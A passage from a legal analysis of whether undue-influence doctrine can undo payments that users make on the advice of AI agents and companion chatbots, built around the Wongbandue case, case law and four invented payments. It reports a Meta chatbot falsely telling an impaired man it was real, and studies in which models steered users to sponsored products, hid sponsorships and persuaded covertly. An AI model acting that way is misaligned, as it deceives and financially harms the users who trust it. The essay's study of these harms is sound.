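Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey who had suffered cognitive problems since a stroke. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he had met on Facebook Messenger and believed was a woman in New York. He fell on the way to the train, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

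Mr Wongbandue's family gave the transcripts to Reuters. The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot* reports that the chatbot, Billie, began each conversation by introducing itself as "your older sister and confidante". Billie's messages were flirtatious. His replies were often garbled, and he wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. When he asked whether Billie was real, it replied "I'm REAL", according to Futurism's *Big Sis Billie*. It also gave him an address and a door code.

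Meta had labelled the chatbot as AI, but not prominently. The chat opened with a warning, but the first few messages seem to have pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type beneath the chatbot's name, and its profile picture carried a blue check, which Meta uses for authentic accounts. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reported that Meta's internal rules did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people. Meta declined to comment on his death.

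A claim of undue influence would need evidence that Mr Wongbandue trusted Billie, not just that he was vulnerable. His stroke made him easier to mislead. He relied on Billie's own assurance about whether she was real and then set off for an unfamiliar address, although his wife was worried about the trip. Those actions are better evidence of trust than his stroke or the number of messages he sent.

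Mr Wongbandue did not make the trip to pay Meta, so his case is not an example of undue influence over a purchase. If he had sent money because he believed Billie was a woman, misrepresentation would have been the simpler claim. Undue influence would matter more if he had known Billie was software and paid anyway, which is a realistic possibility. Huntington thinks attachment to AI companions is a bigger danger than mistaking them for humans. Columbia University describes a study by the business professor Sandra Matz in which messages persuaded people equally well whether or not they knew an AI had written them. A clearer label might have prevented Mr Wongbandue's false belief, but it would not necessarily stop users from trusting a companion they know is artificial.

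### Can a court presume influence over millions of users?

An operator's most obvious objection is that a huge number of people trust its product. Browning puts the number of users at more than 40 million for Replika, 25 million for Character.AI and 150 million for My AI. It would be absurd for a court to presume that undue influence caused every sale to them.

Even if English law presumed that AI agents have influence over all their users, it would not presume undue influence in every payment, because the transaction must also call for explanation and an ordinary subscription does not. Courts already presume that doctors have influence over all their patients, so the number of users is not enough reason to reject a similar presumption for AI agents.

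A more serious problem is that many people probably trust chatbots much as they trust a calculator, to be accurate but not to look after their interests. In a passage of *Etridge* that Ho quotes, Lord Nicholls agreed that the question is whether one person placed sufficient trust in the other, not whether their relationship belongs to a particular type. A chatbot's popularity cannot establish whether an individual user placed that much trust in it.

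Lloyds Bank made a similar objection in 1974. Its lawyer warned, in what Sachs called "somewhat doom-laden terms", that a ruling for Mr Bundy would seriously affect banking practice. Sachs replied that nothing would change for a bank that only explained a guarantee in the usual way. That was a good answer for banks, because most customers did not have a manager advising them at home. It is less reassuring for companion apps, which offer personal attention to every user as their standard product. If 1% of Replika's users depended on it, that would be about 400,000 people.

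The objection therefore rules out a presumption based on use alone, but it does not protect an operator from a user who can prove dependence. An operator that designs its product to encourage attachment also has little ground to complain when many users become attached.

Courts could always presume influence between a companion chatbot and its user, as they do between doctor and patient. Users would not have to expose years of private conversations to prove trust, and operators would know in advance that the rule applied to them. But companion chatbots would be hard to define. Knox and colleagues count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended, so ChatGPT could qualify for one user but not another. A definition based on marketing would be easier to apply, but it would miss people who came to depend on a general assistant and cover many who treat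 a companion as a game.

The existing approach requires each user to prove that they trusted or depended on the agent. It is the most accurate method when the evidence is good, and it distinguishes someone who confides in a chatbot from someone who plans dinner with it. It is also expensive, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $2,000. The users who depend most on an agent may also be least able to explain how that happened. Mr Bundy, who had a heart attack in the witness box, needed legal aid and a helpful answer from the bank's own witness to prove his case.

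A threshold of dependence would be a compromise in which the court inferred trust once a user proved certain facts, and the operator could then offer evidence against that inference. Operators can easily count hours of use, the obvious measure, but no study described here identifies a number of hours at which people begin to depend on an agent. A fixed number would also cover heavy users who trust nothing the agent tells them, and it would exclude someone like Mr Bundy, whom Mr Head visited only once.

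A threshold based on advice would be better. A court could infer trust if the agent had advised the user about money or other important decisions, the user had repeatedly acted on that advice, and the operator's records contained no sign that the user had checked it elsewhere. Users who fell below the threshold, including those who paid out of guilt or fear of losing a companion, could still prove trust or dependence individually. The test would be imprecise, and lawyers would argue about which decisions were important, but it would follow the reasoning in *Bundy* and leave most users outside the presumption.

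Operators could avoid much of the burden by keeping their companions out of users' financial decisions. My AI already comes close to this. When the testers asked it about money, it gave only general information and referred them to other sources or professionals.

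## Deciding whether a payment calls for explanation

A user who proves that they trusted or depended on an AI agent must still show that ordinary motives do not explain the payment. Lord Justice Lindley wrote that test for a gift, but few people give money to AI companies. They buy subscriptions, tokens, insurance and investments. The presumption of undue influence can still help them, because courts have long applied it to sales in which a trusted person got too good a deal.

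### Sales at the wrong price

In *Tate v Williamson*, an Oxford student sold his estate to his financial adviser for half its value. The student drank himself to death at 24, and his executors asked the court to undo the sale. Lord Chelmsford ruled in their favour. Although the student had been paid, selling at half price has the same effect as selling half the land at full price and giving the buyer the rest. Lord Chelmsford added that courts had been "careful not to fetter this jurisdiction" by defining its exact limits, which leaves room for new kinds of adviser.

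An American court went further in *Ferguson and Others v. Dent and Others* (1885), holding that when someone sells land to their own representative at a grossly inadequate price, a court presumes undue influence and the buyer cannot rebut the presumption. In *Beach v. Wilton* (1910), an Illinois court held, with three judges dissenting, that a person in a relationship of trust can have a contract or deed set aside without proving deliberate fraud.

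A court can set aside a sale even when the seller had an ordinary reason to sell. Estates Gazette's *Claughton v Price and others* describes a patient, K, who became friends with their psychiatrist and bought three properties in Florida with the help of loans. K later sold the properties to the psychiatrist and used the proceeds to repay the loans. The High Court set the sale aside, and the psychiatrist's appeal failed.

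In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls gave a substantial gift and a sale at an undervalue as straightforward examples of disadvantageous transactions. Users of AI agents are usually buyers, so they risk paying too much, but their loss is also the difference between price and value. Someone who pays $1,000 for a product worth $500 loses $500 to the seller.

### What to compare the payment with

Neither Lindley's test nor California's statute sets a threshold, but a judge can compare the payment with several things.

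The obvious factor is how much of the user's money the payment took, though that depends on what the judge counts. Mr Pritler's gift in *Hammond* came to 91.6% of his liquid assets but only about 65% of his wealth including his house. Liquid assets are the better base for one large payment, because people can't pay bills with part of a house, and income is the better base for repeated payments. A judge can also consider whether the payment used up the person's main asset. The claim in *De Wind v Wedge* concerned a gift of Mrs Wedge's major capital asset, a property.

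The judge can then compare the payment with the user's past spending and with the market price of what they bought. California's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lists both comparisons as evidence of an unfair result.

Who gains also matters. If a user moves $24,000 into government bonds after a chatbot suggests it, a sensible motive is easy to find. If the money goes into a product that the chatbot's operator sells, the adviser is also the seller, as in *Tate*.

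A judge can also consider who raised the idea, how quickly the user paid and whether anyone kept the payment secret. These signs are stronger evidence under California's factors than under the English presumption. English judges give little weight to who raised the idea if the payment is large enough, as *Hammond* shows.

### Four invented payments

Suppose that each of the following users has already proved that they trusted or depended on the agent.

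- **Case A.** A retired user has $80,000 in savings and has never invested more than $2,000 at once. Her agent recommends a five-year investment that the operator sells, and she puts in $24,000.
- **Case B.** A user of a companion app earns $30,000 a year. Over 12 months he makes 300 purchases of $9 each, mostly for images and voice messages from his companion.
- **Case C.** An assistant recommends an insurance policy that costs $1,200 a year. The insurer pays the operator a commission of $180, which the assistant does not mention. A comparable policy costs $900.
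- **Case D.** A user pays $20 a month for an ordinary subscription to an assistant.

The table assumes that the users in cases C and D also earn $30,000 a year.

| | A: investment | B: small purchases | C: insurance | D: subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in the year | $24,000 | $2,700 | $1,200 | $240 |
| Share of the user's money | 30% of savings | 9% of income | 4% of income | 0.8% of income |
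| Price against the market | Depends on what the investment is worth | No outside market | One third above a comparable policy | The usual price |
| Who gains | Operator | Operator | Insurer, and operator by $180 | Operator |
| Calls for explanation? | Probably | Doubtful, unless the court adds the payments up | Probably not from the price alone | No |

The investment in case A is the strongest claim because it leaves the user with $56,000 she can access, it is 12 times her largest earlier investment, and the money goes to the company whose agent advised her. The operator would reply that retired people often put a third of their savings into one product to earn a return, and that she owns an asset in exchange. That reply is reasonable if the investment is worth $24,000 and she does not need the money for five years. If it is worth $12,000, she has made the same kind of bargain as the student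 in *Tate*. A later fall in its value would make her more likely to sue, but it would not show that the purchase was odd when she made it.

The subscription in case D resembles the reasonable doctor's fee that Lord Nicholls said should never raise the presumption of undue influence. Even if the user depends on the assistant completely, the subscription would not raise the presumption, because people often pay $20 a month for useful software. The user could still try to prove undue influence directly.

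Cases B and C are harder because a judge who looks at one purchase on its own is likely to see nothing wrong.

### Whether to add small payments together

The user in case B makes nearly six $9 purchases a week. Each is 0.03% of his annual income, but over the year they total $2,700, as much as 34 years of Replika's Plus plan would cost. Whether the presumption can apply depends almost entirely on whether the judge considers each purchase separately or the yearly total.

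*Etridge* concerned guarantees and mortgages, so Lord Nicholls had no reason to say how a court should treat hundreds of small purchases. *Hammond* gives some support for adding payments together, because Mrs Osborn moved the money with four cheques and the judges treated them as one gift. But those cheques carried out a single decision, whereas the companion user made 300 decisions and could have stopped after any of them.

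Lord Nicholls's example of Christmas presents suggests that small payments don't call for explanation just because they add up. A daughter who gives her father a $100 present every year for 30 years has given him $3,000, but no judge would ask him to explain it, because each present has an ordinary motive, however often she repeats it. Similarly, someone who buys a $9 lunch on 250 working days spends $2,250 a year, each time for an ordinary reason.

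The better argument for adding payments together is that the number of purchases can be odd. Lord Nicholls quoted an older description of suspicious gifts as "immoderate and irrational", and a judge cannot tell from one purchase whether spending is immoderate. Enjoyment explains why someone buys a voice message from an AI companion, but it is a weaker explanation when someone who used to spend $20 a month starts spending $400 after his wife dies, particularly if most of the purchases follow a prompt from the companion. A court should therefore add the payments together, but not treat the total as suspicious without a change or pattern like this.

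The judge also has to choose a period over which to total the payments, because even the subscription in case D reaches $2,400 after ten years. Comparing the payments with the user's income over the same period removes much of this problem. The subscription then stays at 0.8% of income however long it lasts, and the companion purchases stay at 9%. Comparing the total with savings would be less fair, since almost any subscription could look unaffordable over a long enough period.

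A year is a sensible default period for totaling payments because it covers seasonal spending and most annual plans, but it would hide a short binge. If the companion user made 60 of his purchases in one week, he would have spent $540, which is under 2% of his annual income but about 94% of his weekly income. A judge could look at both the month and the 12 months in which the user spent the most, counting only payments to the same operator after the user began to trust or depend on the agent. Using any 12 consecutive months instead of a calendar year would stop an operator from benefiting when the spending crosses New Year.

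Adding payments together goes beyond what English courts have decided, and it would make the test less predictable for operators. But never adding them together would be worse, because an operator could then avoid the presumption by selling a $2,700 package in 300 parts.

### Commissions the user does not see

The insurance policy in case C raises a different problem, because the operator's commission is hidden. People often pay $1,200 for insurance, and many could have found a cheaper policy. The extra $300 is a disadvantage, but probably not one that only undue influence could explain. The $180 commission gives the operator a reason to recommend the more expensive policy, which makes the purchase much more suspicious. But the user may have to bring a legal claim to find out about the commission, and he has little reason to bring one without knowing about it.

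The commission does not account for the whole difference in price either. If the insurer paid no commission and passed on the full saving, the policy would still cost $1,020, which is $120 more than the alternative. The operator could say that the assistant chose the more expensive policy for its quality, and the user would need the assistant's instructions and records to show otherwise.

Experiments suggest that an agent will often recommend an expensive product if its operator hints that it should. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 AI models act as flight-booking assistants. The models' instructions encouraged but did not require them to favour certain sponsoring airlines. Each model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was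 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Wu and colleagues also varied the commission between 1% and 20%. This had a less consistent effect than the user's wealth, although many models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that there was little room for an increase. A small commission is therefore weak evidence that an agent did not steer the user. In another test, the models recommended the expensive flight 31.5% of the time even though the user could not afford either flight.

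In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight and the model could mention a sponsored alternative. When models mentioned it, they concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and the price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so an agent can evidently steer a purchase without saying anything untrue about the product.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the study on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively. The user in case C might have found the $900 policy by asking for such a table, but someone who trusts their assistant has little reason to ask.

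Comparing similar products does not help if the whole type is bad for the user. A payday loan, for example, may be small enough to look ordinary and still do the borrower a lot of harm. Maier and colleagues instructed models to promote payday lenders, then had a user describe financial distress to them. The public models mentioned such lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts came from a keyword search that included warnings against the lenders, though a manual check suggested that the warnings added less than 2%.

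The exact rates in these studies are somewhat uncertain. Maier and colleagues found that one scoring error had lowered their measured rate of sponsored recommendations to 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%. After fixing the errors, they still measured only 45% for GPT-4o, compared with about 71% in the earlier study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model between the studies.

Operators may not know how much their agents steer people. *TourMart* (2026), a paper on AI travel agents, points out that companies usually test messages by counting bookings. A message that leads travellers to a worse hotel with a higher commission can raise bookings just as much as one that leads them to a better hotel, so an operator could learn from its sales tests that a message worked but not whom it benefited.

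### Whether people notice the steering

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested steering on 2,012 American eBook readers. Each participant chose a book to receive for free from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

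Afterwards, the participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of the named books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
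| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People picked sponsored books at similar rates whether they used the search page or a chatbot. When the chatbot was told to persuade them, the rate more than doubled, and only 22.3% of the people in that group noticed any bias. The labels and warning did not reduce the effect by a statistically significant amount.

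The chatbots often made the other books sound worse by adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. These two tactics were the most strongly associated with people picking a sponsored book. The chatbots rarely made things up. The researchers did not vary the tactics separately, so they cannot be sure which ones changed people's minds. Still, a lawyer in case C should read what the assistant wrote about the $900 policy as closely as its praise for the $1,200 one.

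An earlier experiment suggested that noticing an AI's steering gives people little protection from it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 shopping assistant steered people towards one of two products in an imaginary purchase. About 36% would have switched products if the assistant had steered them the other way. The steering had a significant effect even on the 61% who noticed it.

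These results are much more relevant to case C than to cases A and B. Participants had already come to choose a product, so the chatbots changed which one they picked, not whether they spent money. The book study typically took 11 minutes and nobody paid for a book, so it is weak evidence about someone who invests $24,000 after a year of conversations. The study also does not show that operators now steer users this way. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented system that auctions space inside an assistant's answers, and ChatGPT's ads appear separately below its answers.

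### Purchases at a fair price that the user did not want

Suppose an agent persuades a lonely user to buy a language course at its normal price of $600, and she never opens it. She can't complain that the price was too high, because the course is worth $600 to someone who wants to learn the language. But she has lost $600 on something she would not have bought without the agent.

Salvi and colleagues tried to measure how much participants wanted the book they had picked by letting them keep it or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the groups, with no significant difference between them. They concluded that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a study of simulated shopping agents, describes the result more cautiously as no significant decline on that one measure.

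In every group, most people preferred a dollar to a book they had just picked, so picking it was weak evidence that they wanted it very much. They had not paid for the books, and real buyers might value their purchases more. Even so, the result shows why market price can be a poor measure of what a purchase is worth to a particular person.

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with persuasive chatbots and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop was not statistically significant. A few people evidently thought less of their choice once they knew about the persuasion, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. A court could reasonably expect the same mixture among users who sue, so regret alone should not count for much.

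A judge would learn more about the language course purchase from whether it suited this buyer than from its price. If she had talked for months about visiting relatives abroad, she had an ordinary motive, even if she never started the course. If she had shown no interest in the language until the agent mentioned it, the purchase is harder to explain. At $600 it would probably still be too small to raise the English presumption, unless she had bought several such courses and the judge added them together.

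## Deciding whether the user chose freely after all

Once a user has proved a relationship of trust and a payment that calls for explanation, the operator has to produce evidence that the user chose freely. Operators are likely to rely on notices, confirmation screens and waiting periods, which are cheap to build into an app. English courts have mostly dealt with legal advice, which is more expensive, and have sometimes set gifts aside even when the giver had received it.

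### What independent advice has to cover

The leading case is *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar*, an appeal from the Straits Settlements to the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from British colonies. Inche Noriah was a Malay widow, "wholly illiterate and of great age", according to the judgment in Supreme Today's *Inche Noriah binte Mohamed Tahir v Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1928). In April 1922 she signed a deed of gift to her nephew by marriage. One lawyer drafted the deed and another witnessed it.

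The Privy Council set aside a woman's gift to her nephew even though a lawyer had established that she understood the deed and was signing freely. The lawyer had not asked enough to learn that the gift covered almost everything she owned, and he had not told her that a will would be a better way to benefit her nephew.

Lord Hailsham said that the most obvious way to rebut the presumption is to show that an independent and qualified person fully explained the nature and effect of the gift. The adviser must know all the relevant circumstances and give the advice that a competent and honest adviser would give if acting only for the giver. *Fiduciary Relationships*, an account of the case, points out that the giver does not have to follow the advice, which makes sense because a free person can ignore good advice.

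Even good advice may not free someone from undue influence. Lord Nicholls said in the House of Lords case *Etridge* that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be under someone else's influence. A court therefore has to decide, on all the evidence, whether the advice had an "emancipating effect". The retired man, for example, could understand the price and terms of the $2,000 lifetime plan and still be unable to refuse his companion.

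In *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, the Court of Appeal applied this standard to a man with learning difficulties who gave a house to his sister. The gift failed even though he had seen a solicitor. Lord Justice Mummery said that the advice had to be "relevant and effective to free the donor" from the influence. But the gift stood in CMS's *Glanville and another v Glanville*, where a solicitor had interviewed the giver for at least half an hour. The giver's wife had arranged the visit, so advice to a user is not necessarily worthless just because the operator arranged it. Advice would be much less convincing from someone who depends on the operator for a steady supply of clients.

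### Proving free choice without advice

An operator can also win without showing that the user had any advice. In the Privy Council's *Della Vallery Nolan nee Jude and another v Vandyke Jude* (2024), Austin Jude, an ailing businessman in St Lucia, transferred land to his son Vandyke, who was acting as his lawyer. A lower court set the transfers aside because Vandyke had not proved that his father took independent advice. The Privy Council reversed that decision and held that such advice is "neither necessary nor conclusive". Any evidence that proves the person exercised free and independent judgment is enough.

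Austin had given his daughter Diane a power of attorney, but he made her sign an agreement to consult him about everything. He still did not fully trust Vandyke after a quarrel that had kept them from speaking for nearly eight years. The trial judge found that Austin wanted to "call the shots" despite his illness. The Privy Council said this evidence would have rebutted the presumption of undue influence, although it upheld the transfers mainly because ordinary motives explained them. The law of undue influence in St Lucia is the same as in England.

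The trial judges in both *Nolan* and *Hammond* believed the person who had received the property. This helped Vandyke in *Nolan* more than Mrs Osborn in *Hammond*, because the findings in his case described how his father made decisions, while her lawyer relied mainly on her own good conduct. An operator should therefore look for evidence of what the user did, such as rejecting the agent's first offer or comparing prices elsewhere.

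The law presumes that a client is under his lawyer's influence, so Austin's distrust of Vandyke mattered only later in the analysis. A chatbot user, however, has to prove that he trusted or depended on the agent. If he regularly argued with it and ignored its suggestions, he would probably lose before the court reached rebuttal. At the rebuttal stage, the most important evidence concerns the particular payment.

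### Notices that the agent is an AI

Notifying a user that he is talking to software adds little if he already knows, and it may not make the AI's arguments any less persuasive.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this increase by an estimated 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. Yet 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

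Older participants responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The AI was also labelled an expert, which may have offset any distrust. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes one experiment in which an AI label made arguments significantly less persuasive and another in which it made little difference when the message suited the reader's personality. The second experiment is closer to the situation of a user whose AI companion knows them well.

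In *CompanionSim* (2026), American participants rated companion chatbots lower on likability and cognitive trust (roughly, confidence in their competence) when the chatbots described themselves as AI. But long-term users can become attached while remaining unsure what they are talking to. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that most of the Replika users it studied were deeply engaged but ambivalent about the chatbot's nature. Some felt morally responsible for it whether or not they thought it had humanlike abilities. An operator could use a notice that the chatbot is AI to show that it did not deceive such a user, but it would still need evidence that the user was free to refuse.

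### Disclosing commission and confirming the price

Telling users about a commission gives them a reason to doubt the recommendation. Who tells them also affects whether they feel free to reject it.

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice lotteries for small prizes. In an earlier test, 98% of people had preferred the same lottery, but most advisers won something only if the chooser took the other, worse one. The researchers varied whether choosers learned about this conflict of interest, how they learned about it, and whether the adviser watched them decide.

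| Experiment | What happened | Took the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First | Adviser did not disclose the conflict | 42% |
| First | Adviser disclosed it | 76% |
| Third | Adviser disclosed it | 75% |
| Third | Researchers disclosed it in a private note | 53% |
| Fifth | Adviser disclosed it and watched the choice | 71% |
| Fifth | The same choosers decided again after the adviser left | 41% |

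After a disclosure, choosers trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing meant depriving the adviser of a prize. In the second experiment, the top prize was a $50 voucher, and disclosure raised the share of choosers who took the worse lottery from 30% to 75%. The effect therefore persisted at somewhat higher stakes, although $50 is far less than the payments that would trigger the presumption of undue influence.

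These were face-to-face conversations between people, and a shopper may feel no obligation to help an insurer's chatbot earn $180. But some users feel guilty about neglecting their AI companion, and if the companion itself explained that its maker needed the money, they could hear the disclosure as a plea. Operators should disclose commissions on a separate screen, in neutral language, and let the user decide away from the conversation.

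Even a clear label may not prompt the user to reconsider. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an explanation of the persuasion afterwards put off people who had seen "Sponsored" labels about as much as people who had seen none. Some of those who had seen the labels evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

A confirmation screen does not prove that the user chose freely. In *Hammond v Osborn*, Mrs Osborn asked Mr Pritler whether he was sure, but the Court of Appeal gave her little credit for asking because he did not know what he was giving away. A better screen would state the total, the share of the user's savings it represents, how long the money would be locked up and what a comparable product costs. This would supply the information Mr Pritler lacked, but a user could still press "confirm" because he could not bear to disappoint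 the agent.

People can also make the same bad choice after getting clearer information. In *The Distributional Costs of Effective Consumer Regulation*, Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler found that prominent fee disclosures often made decisions more accurate. But financially vulnerable participants reported more stress and kept choosing immediate access to a card's value, even when fees took as much as 40% of it.

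### Waiting periods, spending caps and trusted people

A waiting period gives the user time to think, and several experiments suggest that people use it. Alycia Chin and Dustin Beckett gave 216 students a form with an easily missed paragraph inviting them to initial it if they wanted to hear about better-paid studies. Fogarty (2018), in *How Mere Presence and Mandatory Waiting Periods Affect Consumer Decisions with Disclosures*, reports that 33% did so after 60 seconds alone with the form, compared with 13% after 60 seconds with an experimenter present and 3% with an experimenter present and no required wait. The published article, *Don't watch me read* (2019), concludes that waiting increases attention to disclosures and that an observer reduces it.

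*Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) measured how waiting periods affect decisions. Online workers divided a set of tasks between two work periods, where putting tasks off usually meant doing more of them in total. They chose to do everything early in 46% of cases without a waiting period, and in 73% when they had to wait an hour between learning the terms and choosing. At a grocery shop in the Democratic Republic of Congo, customers received a coupon for flour that gained value each day they kept it. The share who redeemed it at the first opportunity fell from 25% to 9% when they had to wait a day before they could use it.

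In a laboratory version, people who waited made better choices about the tasks but did no better on a general test of careful thinking, so waiting probably helped by giving them time to consider that specific decision. A waiting period should therefore start after the user has seen the price and the alternatives, because a day's delay before an unexplained charge would give them little to consider.

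No one tried to influence the decision during the delay in any of these waiting experiments. The fifth lottery experiment is closest to the retired man's case, because the adviser had recommended a choice and then left. Many people changed their minds, but 41% still took the worse lottery. The retired man's companion would normally be available throughout the wait. For the delay to be good evidence of free choice, the companion would have to stop discussing the purchase, and the sale should lapse unless the user came back to complete it.

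A spending cap limits the damage, but it isn't enough to show that the user made the payments below it freely. The cap is better evidence of free choice if the user set it before he became dependent on the agent, much as Austin Jude placed conditions on his daughter's power of attorney. It is very weak evidence if the agent can persuade him to raise it during an emotional conversation.

A call to a trusted person can make the user less isolated, as it can when a brokerage firm holds a suspicious payment. But his daughter is not an independent adviser in Lord Hailsham's sense unless she is qualified to judge the product, and she may expect to inherit the money. A court could still give real weight to evidence that she knew the full terms, discussed them with him privately and left the decision to him.

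### When a second AI could count as independent

Human advice is too expensive for most purchases, so an operator might ask the user to consult another AI system. No court appears to have decided whether that counts as independent advice. Lord Hailsham referred to a qualified person, which an AI is not, but under *Nolan* an operator can rely on any evidence of free judgment. A court could therefore consider an AI's advice without treating it as equivalent to a solicitor's.

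The second system should at least come from a different operator, one with no share in the sale and no referral fee from the first operator. A different model is not enough. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in persuasion between the five models they tested, so a second model with the same sales instructions would probably steer the user just as well. The user would need some assurance about who wrote the second system's instructions and who pays for it.

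The second system should also form its opinion without relying on the first agent's account of the deal. If the retired man pastes in his companion's summary and asks how to pay, the second system may just help him pay. It needs to see the contract and his finances, and to be asked directly whether he should buy.

A second system with no information about the first agent would repeat the mistake in *Inche Noriah*, because an adviser must know the relevant circumstances. These include the user's reliance on a companion whose operator will receive the money. It would be sensible for the second system to assess the purchase from the original documents first, and only then read the conversation for signs of pressure or dependence.

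People partly follow AI financial advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension balance among 11 products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choice. Most (81%) did, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. The participants had made their own starting choices, however, and someone whose starting choice came from a trusted companion might change it less.

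A human adviser may have more influence than an AI one. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 people read the same financial advice in different styles. They rated the version in the style of a certified planner above the AI-style version on nine of ten measures, and on eight of ten without source labels. These were ratings of written advice, so they do not show that a planner would free a dependent user from an AI agent's influence.

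The hardest problem arises when the user takes the second system's warning back to his companion and asks whether to believe it, because the companion then gives the final advice. Advice from another AI would be most persuasive in court if the user then questioned the purchase, changed its size or gave his own reasons for going ahead.

### What conversation logs add

Courts developed the presumption partly because influence often leaves no evidence. In *Hammond*, Mr Pritler had directly told only Mrs Osborn that he wanted to give her the money, so the judge had to decide whether to believe her.

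A log can replace much of that testimony. It can show whether the agent stated the full price, mentioned a cheaper alternative, or brought up the purchase again after the user refused. It can also help the operator, for example by showing that the user asked detailed questions, left for a week and returned with a different plan.

A complete log lets a judge test the inference of undue influence against what happened, so an operator might argue that the court no longer needs the presumption. This is only partly right, because a user may have been unable to say no even if the log contains only polite messages. In *Allcard*, the judges found no improper pressure in Miss Skinner's conduct, but they still thought that Miss Allcard had not been free.

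The conversation is also only part of the evidence. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing these systems is difficult without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. A judge would read a companion's message "Take all the time you need" differently if the operator had instructed the companion to use that line because it increased sales. The operator has to rebut the presumption, so failing to produce these records should usually count against it.

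### What would answer the presumption in cases A to D

In case A, the retired user put $24,000 of her $80,000 savings into the operator's investment. The operator's best evidence that she chose freely would be advice from a human financial adviser who knew her savings and needs, explained the five-year term and compared it with investing less. If the adviser suggested $8,000 and she still chose $24,000 for reasons of her own, the operator would have a strong defence. A second AI and a two-week wait might be enough if the investment was fairly priced and the log showed that she had thought about the alternatives. If the investment was worth only $12,000, the operator would need much stronger evidence, because a worse deal for the user requires a stronger explanation.

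Case B concerns 300 purchases of $9, and nobody takes professional advice about a $9 voice message. A confirmation screen for each purchase would show only the $9 price, not the $2,700 total. The most useful safeguard would be a monthly cap that the user set outside the chat, with a running total and a delay before he could raise it. A $50 cap would limit him to $600 a year, which might prevent the presumption from arising at all. If he knowingly set the cap at $225 a month and kept to it, the operator could argue that he had planned to spend that much on something he enjoyed. Without a cap or similar safeguard, the operator would have little evidence that he ever made a decision about the total.

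In case C, the price alone probably does not raise the presumption. If it did, the operator could rebut it by showing that a separate notice had disclosed the $180 commission and that the user had seen the $900 policy in a neutral comparison. If the user then chose the $1,200 policy because he preferred its cover, he had an ordinary reason for paying more. Disclosing the commission without the comparison would be a weaker rebuttal, since the user would know about the conflict but not what it might cost him.

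The $20 subscription in case D does not call for explanation, so no one has to show that the user chose it freely. If users had to get independent advice before buying it, the advice would probably cost more than the subscription.

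## Deciding whose influence it was and who repays

If the operator cannot show that the user chose freely, the user still has to establish who must repay the money. An AI agent has no legal personality, so the user has to claim against a person or company that received the payment, and the court needs a reason to hold that recipient responsible for messages a program wrote.

### Whether a program can hold influence

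The usual definition of undue influence assumes two people or companies. In the Privy Council's *Nature Resorts Ltd v First Citizens Bank Ltd* (2022), Lord Briggs and Lord Burrows described it as one party having so much influence over another that the other does not exercise free judgment. A companion chatbot cannot be a party to a contract, so on a literal reading it cannot have undue influence over anyone.

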